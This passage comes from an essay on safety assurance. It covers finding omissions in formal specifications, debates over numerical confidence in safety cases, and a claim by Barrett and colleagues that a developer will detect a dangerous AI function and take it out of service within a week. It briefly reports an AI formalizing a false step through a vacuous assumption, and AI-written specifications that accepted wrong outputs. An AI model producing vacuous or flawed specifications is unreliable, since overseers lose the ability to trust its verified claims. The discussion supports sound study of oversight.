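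A related check is to look for a situation that satisfies all the assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a 2026 study by Cornish and colleagues, in which an AI system had to formalize the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false step became provable. The pump's specification would have the same fault if it assumed that the pressure never passes the limit, because every program would then meet the requirement to stop when the pressure passes it.

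Challenges like these find statements that are wrong. To find omissions, the engineers can delete assumptions one at a time and ask a model checker, a program that searches every behaviour a model allows, for a history that ends in harm. If they deleted the assumption that the reading follows the pressure, the checker would return a history in which the reading stays at 3 bar while the pressure climbs past the limit. The engineers would then see the effect of frost before thinking of frost, and could ask what might cause it. Rushby describes failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each part of a design could fail, as a manual and incomplete version of this search. An automatic search covers the whole model. On G-VATL, each fuel computer could work normally, lose its outputs or fail, so the pair had only nine combinations of states. A complete search would have included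 the dangerous one, provided the model allowed a running computer to lose its outputs.

Altering the controller's program and checking whether the proof still passes would show whether the pump's specification requires everything the controller already does. This method exposed the gap in IronFleet's specification, but it can't expose a hazard that the program doesn't deal with at all.

Reviewers who didn't write the specification may notice more than the people who did, especially if they don't start from the formula. Rushby recommends running the specification where the logic allows it. The company could ask an operator from a cold plant what the pump should do in a dozen situations and compare the answers with the specification. An AI reviewer is quicker but less dependable. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of AI-written specifications in the verification language Verus. Some of them accepted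 wrong outputs or left out assumptions about the input, and AI judges missed a quarter of these failures.

The sceptic's reply is that people choose the challenges. A model that contains no pipe wall will never return a history in which the wall corrodes. If a search finds nothing, the company can make a precise claim about the kinds of error the search would have exposed, but the search gives no probability for errors of other kinds.

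### Do decisions need a number anyway?

The regulator has to allow the pump or forbid it, and Bloomfield and Rushby think numbers can help with such decisions. They cite the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, which failed partly because people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. They also point out that the standards for aircraft, cars and industrial equipment require more assurance where the risk is greater. A numerical estimate helps engineers decide how much less effort to spend on a less dangerous system.

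In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a 2016 NASA memorandum with a 2017 journal version, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. They changed the inputs in the inventors' published worked examples to extreme values. Nine methods gave implausible results, and they had no suitable published example for the other three.

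Two of Graydon and Holloway's cases concern hazard lists. One method rates a hazard log by asking questions such as whether somebody other than its author checked it and whether information exists on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers with a long history of incompetence who check each other's work. Every answer can be yes, so the method may produce very high confidence in the log.

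In the other case, a system is safe if its engineers have eliminated two hazards and the list of hazards is complete. The method uses a Bayesian network, which links uncertain statements by conditional probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their own method would multiply the 90% confidence that the engineers eliminated the hazards by the confidence that the list is complete. The last figure below applies this rule to Graydon and Holloway's lowest value.

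| Confidence that the list is complete | Confidence in safety, network | Confidence in safety, multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% | 0.09% |

Multiplication is clearly better, since someone who almost completely distrusts the list should not be 86% confident in the system. Bloomfield and Rushby add that they would reject the third argument as unsound before calculating anything. The product is a conservative figure, because a pump with an incomplete list may still be safe. But it depends on the 85%, which the method relies on assessors to supply.

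The defence is less convincing against another of Graydon and Holloway's objections. Averaging two claims with confidence of 95% and 50% gives 72.5%, but replacing the first claim with ten smaller ones, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because an argument normally divides in a natural way, and a smaller piece of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. That seems right for test campaigns, but hazards have no natural unit, and an engineer who divides a hazard into ten may be just as confident about each part as about the whole.

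Graydon and Holloway also argue that some method is not necessarily better than none. A number of unknown quality can do harm, because readers may trust it more than an equally uncertain judgement in words. They propose three tests for any method. Different assessors should get similar results from the same argument, different acceptable arguments for one system should give similar results, and systems given higher confidence should have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby test their formulas mainly on worked examples, and admit that the probabilities in one example were "plucked from the air". They think such calculations still help show which parts of an argument matter most.

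They also acknowledge that numbers misled managers before the Challenger accident, despite the engineers' doubts about the O-rings. The Bay of Pigs and Challenger cases are compatible, because a number helps when someone has a definite opinion that others might misread. For a hazard that nobody has thought of, no one has an opinion to convey, and a precise figure may hide that.

### A number for the response

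The work on advanced AI includes one claim that deals with unconceived hazards without estimating how many there are. Barrett and colleagues consider the claim that a developer will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. For this to happen, monitoring has to detect every new kind of cyber attack within a day, the developer has to update the safety case within five days, and it has to take the system offline within a day of the safety claim becoming false. They put their confidence in these steps at 48%, 81% and 56%. Each figure assumes the earlier steps succeeded, so confidence in the whole claim is the product, about 22%.

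The pump company could similarly claim that any plant that sees the pressure reading stick will report it within a day, that the company will revise the specification within five days, and that within another day every plant will either install the correction or stop its pump. This would cover frost without the company having to name it. The company can also gather evidence for the probabilities by sending plants a false alarm without warning and counting how many respond in time.

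A drill tests whether people respond to a report, but not whether anyone would notice the fault. A pressure reading stuck at 3 bar looks the same as one from a working pump, so the first sign of trouble may be a burst pipe. The claim also doesn't cover harm to the first plant that freezes. It is about limiting the harm that one unconceived hazard can do across all the plants, much as starting with a small fleet limits the harm from an unforeseen fault in a new aircraft.
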